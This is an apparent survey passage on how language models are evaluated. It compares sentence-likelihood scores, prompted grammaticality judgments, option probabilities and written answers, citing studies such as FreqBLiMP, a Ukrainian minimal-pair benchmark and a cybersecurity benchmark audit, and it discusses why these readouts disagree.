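$$\Delta_J=\frac12\left[\log\frac{P(1\mid x_1)}{P(2\mid x_1)}+\log\frac{P(2\mid x_2)}{P(1\mid x_2)}\right]$$

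A readout gets the pair right if its margin is positive.

### Early results

Hu and Levy started the current debate by comparing direct probabilities with three kinds of prompt. They used six models from the Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families and four tasks: predicting a sentence's last word, choosing between two words, judging single sentences, and choosing between two sentences. The direct measurements were at least as accurate as prompting in nearly every test. The correlation between the two readouts across items generally weakened as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from next-word prediction.

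They concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They suggested that likelihood might show a model's competence and prompted answers its performance, a distinction that linguists make for people. In a small follow-up in Mandarin, however, GPT-3.5 chose the right sentence in 80% of pairs when prompted but in only 60% by likelihood.

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) argued in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* that likelihood also works for post-trained models. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters, on sentence pairs that required knowledge of the world, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Likelihood reached accuracies of 71% to 97% across the six models and three sets of pairs. When prompted instead, Falcon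 and MPT performed at chance with all four prompts, while Mistral did better than chance with some.

This makes likelihood the safer choice for an unfamiliar small model, but tuning may still affect the measurement. In nine comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, likelihood accuracy fell in five, stayed the same in three and rose in one. For Mistral on the hardest pairs, it fell from 82% to 73%, while accuracy with the best prompt rose from 63% to 84%. A researcher could therefore report that tuning made Mistral worse or better at the same task, depending on the readout.

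### Three readouts before and after post-training

The same conflict appears in much larger models. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 BLiMP patterns with common, rare and very rare words, which gave them 201,000 pairs. They scored each pair in three ways. The first was the likelihood of the bare sentence. The second was its likelihood after a short statement that the following sentence is grammatically acceptable. For the third, they asked whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the rescaled probability of "Yes". These are the accuracies for the three large models that they tested both before and after post-training:

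| Model | Version | Bare sentence | After the statement | Yes/No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | post-trained | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | post-trained | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | post-trained | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

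Post-training lowered Gemma's accuracy by 18.5 percentage points when measured by bare likelihood, but raised it by 7.2 points on the Yes/No question. Llama's likelihood accuracy rose by 1.1 points, which contradicts the paper's statement that instruction tuning consistently reduces it. With so many pairs, chance in the choice of sentences can't explain that rise. The fall for Qwen2.5-72B was about as small, so Gemma is the only evidence of a large loss. The improvement on the Yes/No question was more consistent, appearing in all three large models. But the smaller Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy on both readouts after post-training, from 77.9% to 73.9% by bare likelihood and from 81.7% to 78.7% on the Yes/No question.

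White and Arase suggest that the likelihood of a bare sentence may reflect a post-trained model's preference for dialogue. The middle column gives this some support, since adding one sentence of context raised the post-trained Gemma's accuracy by 7.3 points and the base model's by only 2.6. But most of the gap between the two versions remained. Scoring the sentence as an assistant's reply would test the explanation more directly, but none of the three readouts does this.

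The rule for counting a right answer also affects these comparisons. Suppose the log-odds of "Yes" are 3 for the good sentence and 2 for the bad one. The model would answer "Yes" to both, but with a higher probability for the good one. White and Arase count this pair as right. Hu and Levy's rule for single sentences gives the model half credit, and the rule Kauf and colleagues used gives it none. Some of the poor results for prompts in the earlier studies may therefore reflect a general tendency to say "Yes" (or "No") rather than an inability to tell the sentences apart.

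### Statements and questions across model sizes

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* extends the comparison to factual knowledge. The study took 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets and used a language model to turn each answer option into a statement. It then tested 95 models in two ways. A model got a question right by likelihood if it gave the true statement the highest average log-probability per token. The same models also answered the original questions by writing the letter of an option.

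Accuracy measured by sentence likelihood rose slowly with model size, and instruction tuning had little effect on it. Prompted accuracy was often lower in small models, but it rose steeply with size and was far higher in the largest models. With instruction tuning, prompting overtook likelihood at a smaller model size.

In a control experiment with 51 models, *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* still used probabilities, but scored each option after the question and the full list of options. These scores grew with model size at a rate not significantly different from that of the prompted answers ($p=0.58$). The difference in scaling therefore seems to come mainly from whether the model sees the question and the alternatives, rather than from whether the researcher reads probabilities or written answers. The evidence for this is moderate, because a nonsignificant difference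 doesn't prove that the rates are equal, and the two scores correlated at only 0.54 across models, although both rise with size.

Different growth rates also do not prove that there are two constructs. If statement likelihood were a weak indicator of knowledge, it would rise slowly as knowledge grew. It could be weak because a true statement can lose probability to other wordings of the same fact, and because the model processes each statement without the competing ones in context. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the two methods succeed on the same questions, but the study leaves the analysis of mismatched items to future work.

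### Answers that follow the order of the options

A model prompted for a judgment may favor an answer's label or position, a problem that likelihood avoids. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) measured this with 1,444 minimal pairs and 19 models. The researchers asked each model which of two sentences, A or B, follows the norms of standard Ukrainian, then asked again with the sentences swapped. Order consistency is the share of pairs on which a model picks the same sentence both times. Random answers would give about 0.5. Ten models scored below 0.05 because they almost always chose the same letter, whichever sentence it stood for. Only four models, all instruction-tuned, exceeded the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance.

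For models with low consistency, Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that prompted accuracy reflects answer position rather than grammar. Their main example is the base model Gemma-3-12B, which had the third-highest prompted accuracy, 84.6%, but a consistency of only 0.19.

This conclusion goes too far, because accuracy here depends on the average margin over both orders. Suppose a model adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever sentence is labeled A, and 0.5 to those of the correct sentence. The margin in favor of the correct sentence is then 3.5 when it is labeled A and $-2.5$ when it is labeled B. The model picks A both times, so it is inconsistent, but the average margin is 0.5 and the pair counts as correct. A pure preference for A would cancel out and leave accuracy near 50%. A score of 84.6% over 1,444 pairs therefore indicates that Gemma's probabilities contained information about Ukrainian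 grammar, even though its most probable letter usually did not. Order consistency is a good check on the answers users would see, but a low value isn't enough reason to discard the averaged readout.

The averages for the six grammatical topics are also more encouraging than the paper's emphasis on position suggests:

| Topic | Sentence likelihood | Prompted judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 95.1% | 83.8% |
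| Adjective agreement | 86.9% | 78.5% |
| Agreement after numerals | 84.5% | 75.6% |
| Expressions borrowed from Russian | 77.3% | 68.1% |
| Case required by the verb | 76.8% | 64.8% |
| Vocative (form used to address someone) | 15.3% | 32.5% |

Both methods rank the topics in the same order, and both score well below chance on the vocative, where models favor the ordinary form of a name over the form the standard requires. Six averages are weak evidence that the methods measure the same construct, but two unrelated measures would be unlikely to score so far below chance on the same topic.

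### Equal accuracy on different items

MamayLM, a Ukrainian adaptation of Gemma, was right on 86.8% of these pairs by likelihood and 86.7% by prompt. Babarytskyi and colleagues applied McNemar's test, found no difference, and described the two methods as agreeing. But the test only compares the number of pairs that likelihood gets right and the prompt gets wrong with the number for which the reverse is true. It would show no difference whether the two methods failed on the same 190 or so pairs or on entirely different ones.

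The possibilities are easier to see with round numbers. Suppose that likelihood and judgment are each right on 80 of 100 pairs:

| Both right | Only likelihood right | Only judgment right | Both wrong | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 68 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 76% | 0.25 |
| 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68% | 0.00 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what the two accuracies would produce by chance. In the third row, the two methods fail independently of each other, yet they still agree on 68% of pairs. Every row has the same accuracies, so we can't determine from them which row applies.

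Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured agreement between sentence likelihoods and prompted judgments in 21 open models, using 1,048 English minimal pairs and eight prompts. All the models performed above chance by both methods, and most were accurate, but kappa was only about 0.25. Within each model, the correlation between the likelihood and judgment margins never exceeded 0.25.

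The correlations come from the 294 pairs that remained after the researchers removed those on which nearly all models agreed. Removing these easy pairs narrows the range of margins, which usually lowers a correlation, and noise from individual prompts lowers it further. But noise would have to be severe to explain the whole result. For a true correlation of 0.8 to appear as 0.25, the product of the two measures' reliabilities would have to be about 0.10.

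The Ukrainian data allow a similar calculation for one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B. Only the likelihood comparison was correct on 10.4% of pairs, and only the prompted answer was correct on 6.9%. Together with overall accuracies of 76.6% by likelihood and 73.1% by prompt, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.54, twice the typical value in the English study. But vocative pairs make up a fifth of the set, and the model got only a quarter of them right by likelihood. If its prompted answers were also mostly wrong on these pairs, they could account for much of the agreement.

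### What would explain the disagreement?

There are three main explanations for the differences between likelihood and judgment, and we can write them all with one pair of equations:

$$\Delta_L=\lambda_L\,g+c+e_L,\qquad \Delta_J=\lambda_J\,h+e_J$$

Here $g$ is the model's grammatical preference as it affects likelihood, and $h$ is its grammatical preference as it affects judgments. The term $c$ contains the effects of length, word frequency and style on the likelihood margin, and $e_L$ and $e_J$ are noise.

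| Explanation | Assumption | Expected item-level correlation, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| One construct with a task-demand penalty | $h=g$ and $c=0$, but $\lambda_J$ is small in weak models | close to one wherever the model can do the task |
| Two constructs | $g$ and $h$ are different quantities | below one even in strong models and well-matched pairs |
| One construct plus contamination | $h=g$, but $c$ varies between pairs | low at first, close to one after controlling for length, frequency and style |

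A single correlation can't distinguish contamination from a difference in constructs. If both loadings are one and there is no noise, the correlation is 0.5 when the contamination $c$ has three times the variance of $g$, but also when the two measures reflect different constructs that correlate at 0.5. Contamination alone would lower the correlation to 0.25 only if $c$ had 15 times the variance of $g$. That is a lot for sentences that differ by a single word, although noise and the removal of easy pairs would reduce the amount required.

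According to the task-demand argument, a question also tests whether a model can understand what "grammatical" means, follow the instruction and connect its answer to the right label. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, reports that Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank observed that the resulting gap between likelihood and prompted accuracy shrinks as models become more capable. Results from small models fit this account well. The base version of Gemma-4-E4B, for example, was right on 77.3% of the FreqBLiMP pairs by likelihood and 52.9% with the Yes/No question.

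But a penalty can only lower prompted scores, so it can't explain why they exceeded likelihood scores among models with at least 70 billion parameters in the study by Song and colleagues, and in all three large post-trained models in FreqBLiMP. Either likelihood measures grammatical knowledge imperfectly, or prompted judgments also depend on something besides that knowledge.

Pasternak tested whether style distorts likelihood, using pairs of sentences that differ in which word is emphasized. The context determines whether "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" or "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is right, for example. The test gave 17 post-trained models 282 pairs with eight common kinds of emphasis, such as capitals and bold type. Unlike White and Arase, Pasternak measured likelihood inside the chat format, with the sentence as part of the assistant's reply. Choosing the likelier sentence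 was more accurate than chance for every model, and more accurate than prompting for the smaller ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking for a choice between the two sentences worked much better, and accuracy reached 95.3%.

Chat models rarely add unrequested emphasis, so both sentences are unusual as replies. If this unfamiliar style interferes with likelihood, stranger markers should interfere more. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols around the emphasized word. Accuracy fell more under likelihood than under forced choice, even after adjusting for starting accuracy. The number of cases in which a forced-choice prompt significantly beat likelihood rose from five to twelve. This is the best evidence for contamination because the experiment changed the style but not the grammatical contrast, though it covers only one rather unusual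 part of grammar.

The choice of which tokens to sum can also contaminate a sentence's score. Kauf and colleagues tested sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", either after a context in which the girl had dressed up as a canary or after one that only called a child cute. The key word, here "beak", was more probable after the context that explained it in 90–99% of items, but the whole sentence was more probable in only 76–84%. Once the surprising word has appeared, the models adjust their predictions to it, and the remaining words add differences in probability that have little to do with whether that word made sense.

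The effect of length is just as hard to remove, because correcting for it can contaminate the score in another way. Ukrainian vocatives are on average about half a token longer than ordinary names, which tends to lower their score when token log-probabilities are summed. Dividing by the number of tokens raised average accuracy on the vocative from 15.3% to 32.3%, but lowered it on the other five topics, for example from 77.3% to 64.9% on borrowed expressions.

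Word frequency had little effect on the base models' likelihood accuracy in FreqBLiMP. The typical content word in the rarest set is about 160 times less common than the typical one in the most common set. The rarer words made sentences much less probable, but reduced accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Minimal pairs are meant to cancel the effect of rare words, and they largely did.

Some results are easier to explain if the two readouts measure different constructs. In FreqBLiMP, rare words lowered accuracy by about 15 points under both readouts on one test of passives, but their effects differed greatly between readouts on other patterns. On pairs testing whether a verb can appear without its object, average accuracy fell by 14.4 points under Yes/No scoring and only 1.6 under likelihood. Part of this difference may be a floor effect, since accuracy started at 67% under likelihood and 87%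 under Yes/No. White and Arase also found that native speakers had more trouble with the rare-word versions of several patterns on which the models declined, so rare words had made some pairs unclear.

Song and colleagues tested more directly whether prompted judgments and sentence probabilities draw on the same knowledge. If a model uses its own sentence probabilities when it answers, its judgments should predict those probabilities better than they predict a very similar model's. They compared models with their tuned versions, with others from the same family, and with copies trained from different random starting points, and found no such advantage. Similar models did predict each other better than dissimilar ones, which would happen if they had learned similar facts about English. However, even a model's own two readouts correlate at 0.25 or less, so an advantage would have to be fairly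 large to show up.

Measures of one construct should also predict the same outside outcomes. People read improbable words more slowly, and *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) reports that models' word probabilities predicted reading times better than the models' answers to direct questions about how hard the words were to process. This is consistent with likelihood measuring expectation, which overlaps with grammaticality but is not identical to it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models' internal representations may also encode grammaticality as distinct from string probability.

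Pasternak compares sentence likelihood to language production and prompted judgment to comprehension. Likelihood measures how likely the model is to produce a sentence, while a judgment is its response to a sentence in the prompt, and the two need not draw on the same knowledge. On this view, neither readout is the true measure of a model's grammar, and low agreement between them doesn't mean that either is flawed.

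Small models do show a task-demand penalty, but it can't be the whole explanation. Experiments support contamination better than they support a second construct, yet the known sources of contamination seem too weak to explain a kappa of 0.25. Until researchers can tell how much each contributes, they should treat likelihood and judgment as separate protocols. A base model's likelihood score shouldn't be the baseline for a post-trained model's prompted score.

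Babarytskyi and colleagues released both scores for every pair and all 19 models. Researchers could use these data to separate the explanations by correlating the margins within each grammatical topic and checking whether the correlation rises after controlling for differences in length and word frequency. Correcting for noise would also require new judgments with several wordings of the question, because the study used only one.

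## Option probability, most probable option and written answer

These studies scored prompted judgments in different ways. White and Arase compared the probabilities of "Yes", while *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* had models write the letter of an option. Exam leaderboards differ in the same way, since some publish the probabilities that models gave to the right answers and others whether the models' written answers were right.

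### Three records of one response

When a model responds to a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can record the option probability of the correct answer, whether the correct answer is the most probable option, or whether the written answer is correct. The first is a number between 0 and 1, and the other two are either right or wrong.

Even the first two can disagree, although they come from the same probabilities. Suppose that three models answer four questions with two options each, and give the correct options these probabilities:

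| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Mean probability | Accuracy by top option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.775 | 75% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.475 | 75% |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 100% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but A's mean probability is much higher. Model C has the highest accuracy but a lower mean probability than A.

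The mean probability is the accuracy expected if a model picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities. Model C would then get only 2.2 of the four questions right on average. Accuracy by top option is the accuracy of a model that always picks the most probable option, as happens when an evaluator sets the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to zero.

Accuracy by top option tends to be the higher of the two, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose that a model gives the options probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, and that each option is correct with exactly that probability. Then

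$$\text{expected accuracy}=\max_i p_i,\qquad \text{expected probability of the correct option}=\sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model is calibrated, the mean probability it gives the correct option is the sum of its squared option probabilities, which can't exceed the largest probability. For example, if the probabilities on every question are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected accuracy is 70% but the mean probability of the correct option is 0.52. Two leaderboards could therefore correctly publish 70 and 52 for the same model and prompt. The gap closes as the largest probability approaches one.

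The written answer can differ from both the option probabilities and the most probable option. A model may open with a polite phrase, reason at length before it chooses, or decline to answer, and the scorer may misread what it wrote.

### Letters, full texts and competing wordings

An evaluator who reads probabilities also has to decide which text to score. If the prompt labels the options with letters, the evaluator can score a single token for each option, so length doesn't matter. But a preference for a letter or a position can affect the score, as it did with the Ukrainian sentence pairs. Scoring the full text of each option avoids letters, but an answer can then lose probability to other wordings of the same answer.

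*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and illustrated it with a question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with options that include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". A model may well put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is a correct answer but isn't an option. "Puddle" can then score higher than "Whirlpool bath" because "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase. The same thing happens if we ask for the most populous nation in North America and replace the option "USA" with "U.S. of A.", which is so unusual that GPT-3 scores "Canada" higher.

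Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a short generic phrase $x_0$, such as "the answer is:", without the question:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_0)}$$

Suppose that "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the generic phrase, while "Puddle" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but dividing each option's first probability by its second gives scores of 200 for "Whirlpool bath" and 10 for "Puddle", so the corrected method picks "Whirlpool bath".

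Holtzman and colleagues' method beat the alternatives on most of their datasets, but not on all of them. These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-3 model on three:

| Dataset | Raw probability | Average log-probability per token | Divided by generic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

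Each rule gives the highest accuracy in one row. Within a row, the model and the options stay the same, but the choice of rule changes accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points. A base model's score from option texts is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the rule.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* shows how to tell when competing wordings can't have changed the model's choice. Let $M$ be the total probability on the listed options, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities of the two most probable ones. The choice is safe if

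$$1-M<P_1-P_2$$

For example, if "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, "Puddle" would rise only to 0.45, still below "Whirlpool bath". For instruction-tuned models that saw the list of options and two worked examples, competition between wordings of the same answer could have changed at most 5% of the choices. In the models that benefited from seeing the options, dividing each option's probability by its generic probability generally lowered accuracy.

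The guarantee does not extend to the chosen option's probability. In the same example, the rescaled probability of "Whirlpool bath" is $0.55/0.90=0.61$. The probability of the right idea would be 0.55 if the remaining 0.10 belonged to other words for a puddle, and 0.65 if it belonged to other words for a bath. An evaluator who uses the probability itself, for instance to check calibration, still has to allow for this uncertainty.

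### The first token and the written answer

Scoring letters avoids the problem of competing wordings, but it assumes that the model is about to write a letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on six post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The study compared the most probable letter at the start of the reply with the option given in the full reply, as identified by a trained classifier. Each question appeared ten times with its options in different orders.

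On 414 questions from opinion surveys, the option with the most probable first token differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model. Refusals explained part of this, but many replies that did choose an option also disagreed with the first token. When the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", C was the most probable option about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% when the prompt instead had an instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

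The records also disagreed on MMLU, where answers are right or wrong:

| Model | Choices that differed | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |

As with likelihood and judgment, two measures can have similar accuracies but disagree on individual questions. Mistral's two scores are 0.4 points apart, but the underlying choices differ on one question in ten.

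A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found an even larger gap for Gemma-7B, which scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. Gemma usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so its letter came at the third token. Reading the letter there made its choices slightly more stable when the questions changed, but its written answers were still more stable. For Mistral, which usually started with the letter, the two methods were about equally stable.

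All of these models are obsolete, but newer models are no less habitual in how they open their replies. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) measured the probability of the first meaningful token in replies to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The post-trained Gemma4-31B-it gave its most probable opening an average probability of 0.995, and Qwen3.6-27B gave its own 0.974. The base version of Gemma had a much flatter distribution.

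Kim and No also forced models to begin with less probable tokens and then let them continue normally. The 20th most probable opening had an average probability of about three in ten million in Gemma4-31B-it, but starting with it lowered accuracy only from 96.66% to 96.63%. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 55.3% in the base model and from 96.4% to 90.1% in Qwen3.6-27B. A post-trained model's strong preference for one opening is thus mostly stylistic and has little bearing on whether its solution will be right.

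These openings are words such as "To" or "Let", so the figures don't measure how concentrated the probabilities of answer letters are. They do suggest that when a model habitually opens with a phrase, the letters share only a tiny remainder of the probability, so the evaluator should check the option mass before using their ratio. If the model opens with a letter and is just as certain of it, the correct option's probability will probably be close to 0 or 1 on nearly every question. Its mean will then almost equal accuracy scored by the most probable option, and the probability will add little to a record of which answers were right.

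### One ability estimate from two kinds of record

In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Masayuki Takayama and Shohei Shimizu combine probabilities and right-or-wrong answers in a single item response model. They express the expected score $\mu_{ij}$ of language model $i$ on item $j$ with the two-parameter logistic model, multiplying its log-odds by a conventional constant of 1.702.

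Let $Q_{ij}$ be the option probability of the correct answer, and let $K_{ij}$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The central assumption is that, for a given ability and item, both have the same expected value:

$$E[Q_{ij}]=E[K_{ij}]=\mu_{ij}$$

If so, one fitting procedure works for both. Each observation $y$, whether a fraction or a 0 or 1, adds a loss of

$$-\,y\log\mu_{ij}-(1-y)\log(1-\mu_{ij})$$

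The slope of this loss with respect to the log-odds is $\mu_{ij}-y$, which averages to zero at the true parameter values for either kind of record. The procedure can therefore estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations by minimizing the total loss.

This makes it possible to place models on one scale even if only their right and wrong answers are available. Probabilities are also more precise than right-or-wrong answers. Since $Q_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1, its variance can't exceed $\mu_{ij}(1-\mu_{ij})$, the variance of a right-or-wrong answer with the same expected value. In simulations where the assumption held by design, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities made the item estimates slightly more precise than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers.

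They then applied the method to MMLU, fitting each of its 57 subjects separately. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard supplied option probabilities, and Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) supplied answers marked right or wrong. Of the 6,544 models, 57 appeared only on HELM, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and 22 appeared on both.

Takayama and Shimizu used those 22 models to check the assumption. They held the item parameters fixed and estimated each model's ability separately from each source. The abilities estimated from HELM tended to be higher. When Takayama and Shimizu replaced the leaderboard's probabilities with right-or-wrong scores for the most probable option, the leaderboard accuracy came much closer to HELM's. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from comparing probabilities with right-or-wrong scores. For the calibrated model described above,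 an accuracy of 70% and a mean probability of 0.52 would correspond to abilities 0.45 between-model standard deviations apart, on items with average difficulty for the scale and a discrimination of 1.

Some differences remained after the conversion, and their size and direction varied across individual models and subjects. The leaderboards also used different prompts and may have tested different versions of a model under the same name.

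This comparison is weak evidence about longer written answers, because HELM allowed only one generated token. At temperature zero, that token is the most probable one in the vocabulary. It will match the most probable option unless a token other than an option letter is more probable, or the prompts differ enough to change the choice. Judging by their names, only four of the 22 models are chat or instruction-tuned, so the behavior of post-trained models could hardly affect the result.

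The joint model assumes that the records are equivalent and has no way to discover that they aren't. It gives each model one ability and each item one difficulty and discrimination, whatever the source. Suppose that HELM's method raises the log-odds of a right answer by $\delta$ on every item:

$$\log\frac{\mu_{ij}}{1-\mu_{ij}}=1.702\,a_j(\theta_i-b_j)+\delta$$

If a model appears only on HELM and the items have similar discriminations, an ability higher by $\delta/(1.702\,a)$ fits its answers as well as a shift of $\delta$ does. The ability estimate then includes the whole shift, so the model looks more able than one with the same knowledge on the other leaderboard. For a model on both, the single ability estimate falls between the two that the leaderboards would give separately.

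An evaluator could add $\delta$ to the model and estimate it from the 22 models, which would serve as anchors. But one constant can't correct gaps whose direction varies by model and subject. Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge that they can't verify the assumption from their records, and call for collecting both kinds of response from the same fixed models under matched prompts and sampling settings.

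Combining the records made the ability estimates for these 22 models less precise than using probabilities alone. With fixed items, the typical standard error was 0.126 from probabilities alone, 0.502 from HELM alone and 0.175 from both. Precision fell because the method gives every observation equal weight, including the noisier HELM answers. Combining the records does cover more models, but for those that appear only on HELM, the comparison depends entirely on the assumption.

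### Opposite shifts in a cybersecurity audit

A shift that is the same for all models leaves their ranking intact. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found shifts that are far from uniform. They scored eight open-weight models on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. One method ranked the options by log-probability. The other had the model write a reply and searched it for an answer with a fixed text pattern. Later they generated new replies under standardized settings and had an LLM judge identify the answers. These are the scores of five of the models:

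| Model | Log-probability | Written reply, pattern search | New reply, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.7% | 25.5% | 84.7% |
| Primus-Merged-8B | 73.8% | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The last column averages the benchmark's five parts.

In the first two columns, Gemma ranks first of the eight models by log-probability and seventh by pattern search, while Qwen ranks seventh by log-probability and ties for first by pattern search. Their scores shift in opposite directions between the two methods, and together the shifts turn Gemma's 27.4-point lead over Qwen into a 40.2-point deficit. Subtracting an average difference between the methods from every model's score would not change this reversal.

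Such large shifts are unusual. The median gap between the methods across the eight models was 2.8 points, and Llama's two scores were almost identical. The direction of the gap can also vary between tests for the same model. On the 100 computer-security questions of MMLU, Qwen scored higher by log-probability (80.0%) than by pattern search (57.0%). However, that comparison changes the format as well as the scoring method, because on this test Berriche and colleagues used plain text for log-probabilities and chat templates for generated replies.

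Failed scoring is a simpler explanation for differences between log-probabilities and written answers than the idea that they measure different kinds of knowledge. Accuracy can depend heavily on the rule used to extract an answer. When Berriche and colleagues applied two of the benchmark's own rules to the same replies by Primus-Merged, accuracy was 0.3% if the reply had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% if it only had to begin with it. Generation settings can distort accuracy just as much. The benchmark's official script stops a reply at the first line break, which cut Qwen off before it had given any answer. Qwen scored 0.0% with this rule and 85.9%, the figure in the table, after the researchers removed it.

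The standardized replies support this explanation. Gemma and Qwen score only 0.3 points apart on them, so Gemma's 45.7% and Qwen's 59.2% both badly understated what the models could answer. GPT-OSS is more worrying because its first two scores agree closely and are both near the 25% expected from guessing, yet it got 84.7% when it could reply under suitable settings. An evaluator who took the agreement between the first two methods as convergent evidence would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about cybersecurity.

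"Extraction failure" is too narrow a name for the problem, however. The standardized run changed the prompts, generation settings and extraction together. In a separate analysis of ten models, Berriche and colleagues changed these one stage at a time and compared the rankings before and after each change. On RedSage-Bench, the rank correlation was 0.55 when they generated new replies but kept a fixed extraction rule, and 0.72 when they kept the new replies but switched to the LLM judge. Generating new replies therefore changed the ranking more than changing the extraction method did. The audit also compares averages, so it can't show whether models get the same questions right under log-probability scoring as in properly scored written answers.

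### Models without a comparable probability

Evaluators can't make this comparison for many current models. Berriche and colleagues excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from it because the interfaces they used did not provide the necessary token probabilities.

Reasoning models present a deeper difficulty, even when their weights are public. They write out a chain of reasoning $r$ before they answer, so the probability of a final answer $a$ is an average over all the chains that the model might write:

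$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

When a model reasons before answering, the probability that it writes a given letter is a sum over all possible reasoning chains, and there are far too many to add up. The letter's probability right after the question leaves out the reasoning, and its probability after one chain, $P(a\mid x,r)$, depends on what that chain concluded, so neither measures how likely the model is to write that letter as its answer.

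An evaluator can estimate that quantity by running the language model repeatedly with random sampling and counting how often it answers correctly. Takayama and Shimizu's model accepts such counts. If 14 of 20 independent runs are correct, the estimate is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.10, which is much less precise than a probability read directly from a language model. The estimate also still measures what the model answers after reasoning. Putting it on the same scale as another model's letter probabilities would require evidence that the two have the same expected value, which they probably don't for a question that takes several steps to solve.

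## Separating the effect of post-training from that of the chat template

Many open-weight models provide comparable probabilities before and after post-training. But the usual comparison changes the weights and the format together, so separating their effects requires running both versions of the model in both formats.

### The crossed design

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* has all four conditions for the Qwen2.5 models. Its readout is a margin: the average log-probability per token of the better of two replies, minus that of the worse one. The RewardBench dataset determines which reply is better. Over 5,120 pairs of replies, the models with 7 billion parameters had these average margins:

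| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Post-trained | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The margin rises by 0.49 from the top left to the bottom right. The template's share of this rise depends on which change we make first. If we change the weights first, post-training adds 0.15 and the template adds 0.34. If we change the format first, the template adds 0.02 and post-training adds 0.47. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the weights and the format interact; the template hardly affects the base model but nearly doubles the post-trained model's margin. A researcher who didn't test the base model in the template could make only the first calculation, and would attribute 69% of the rise to the template.

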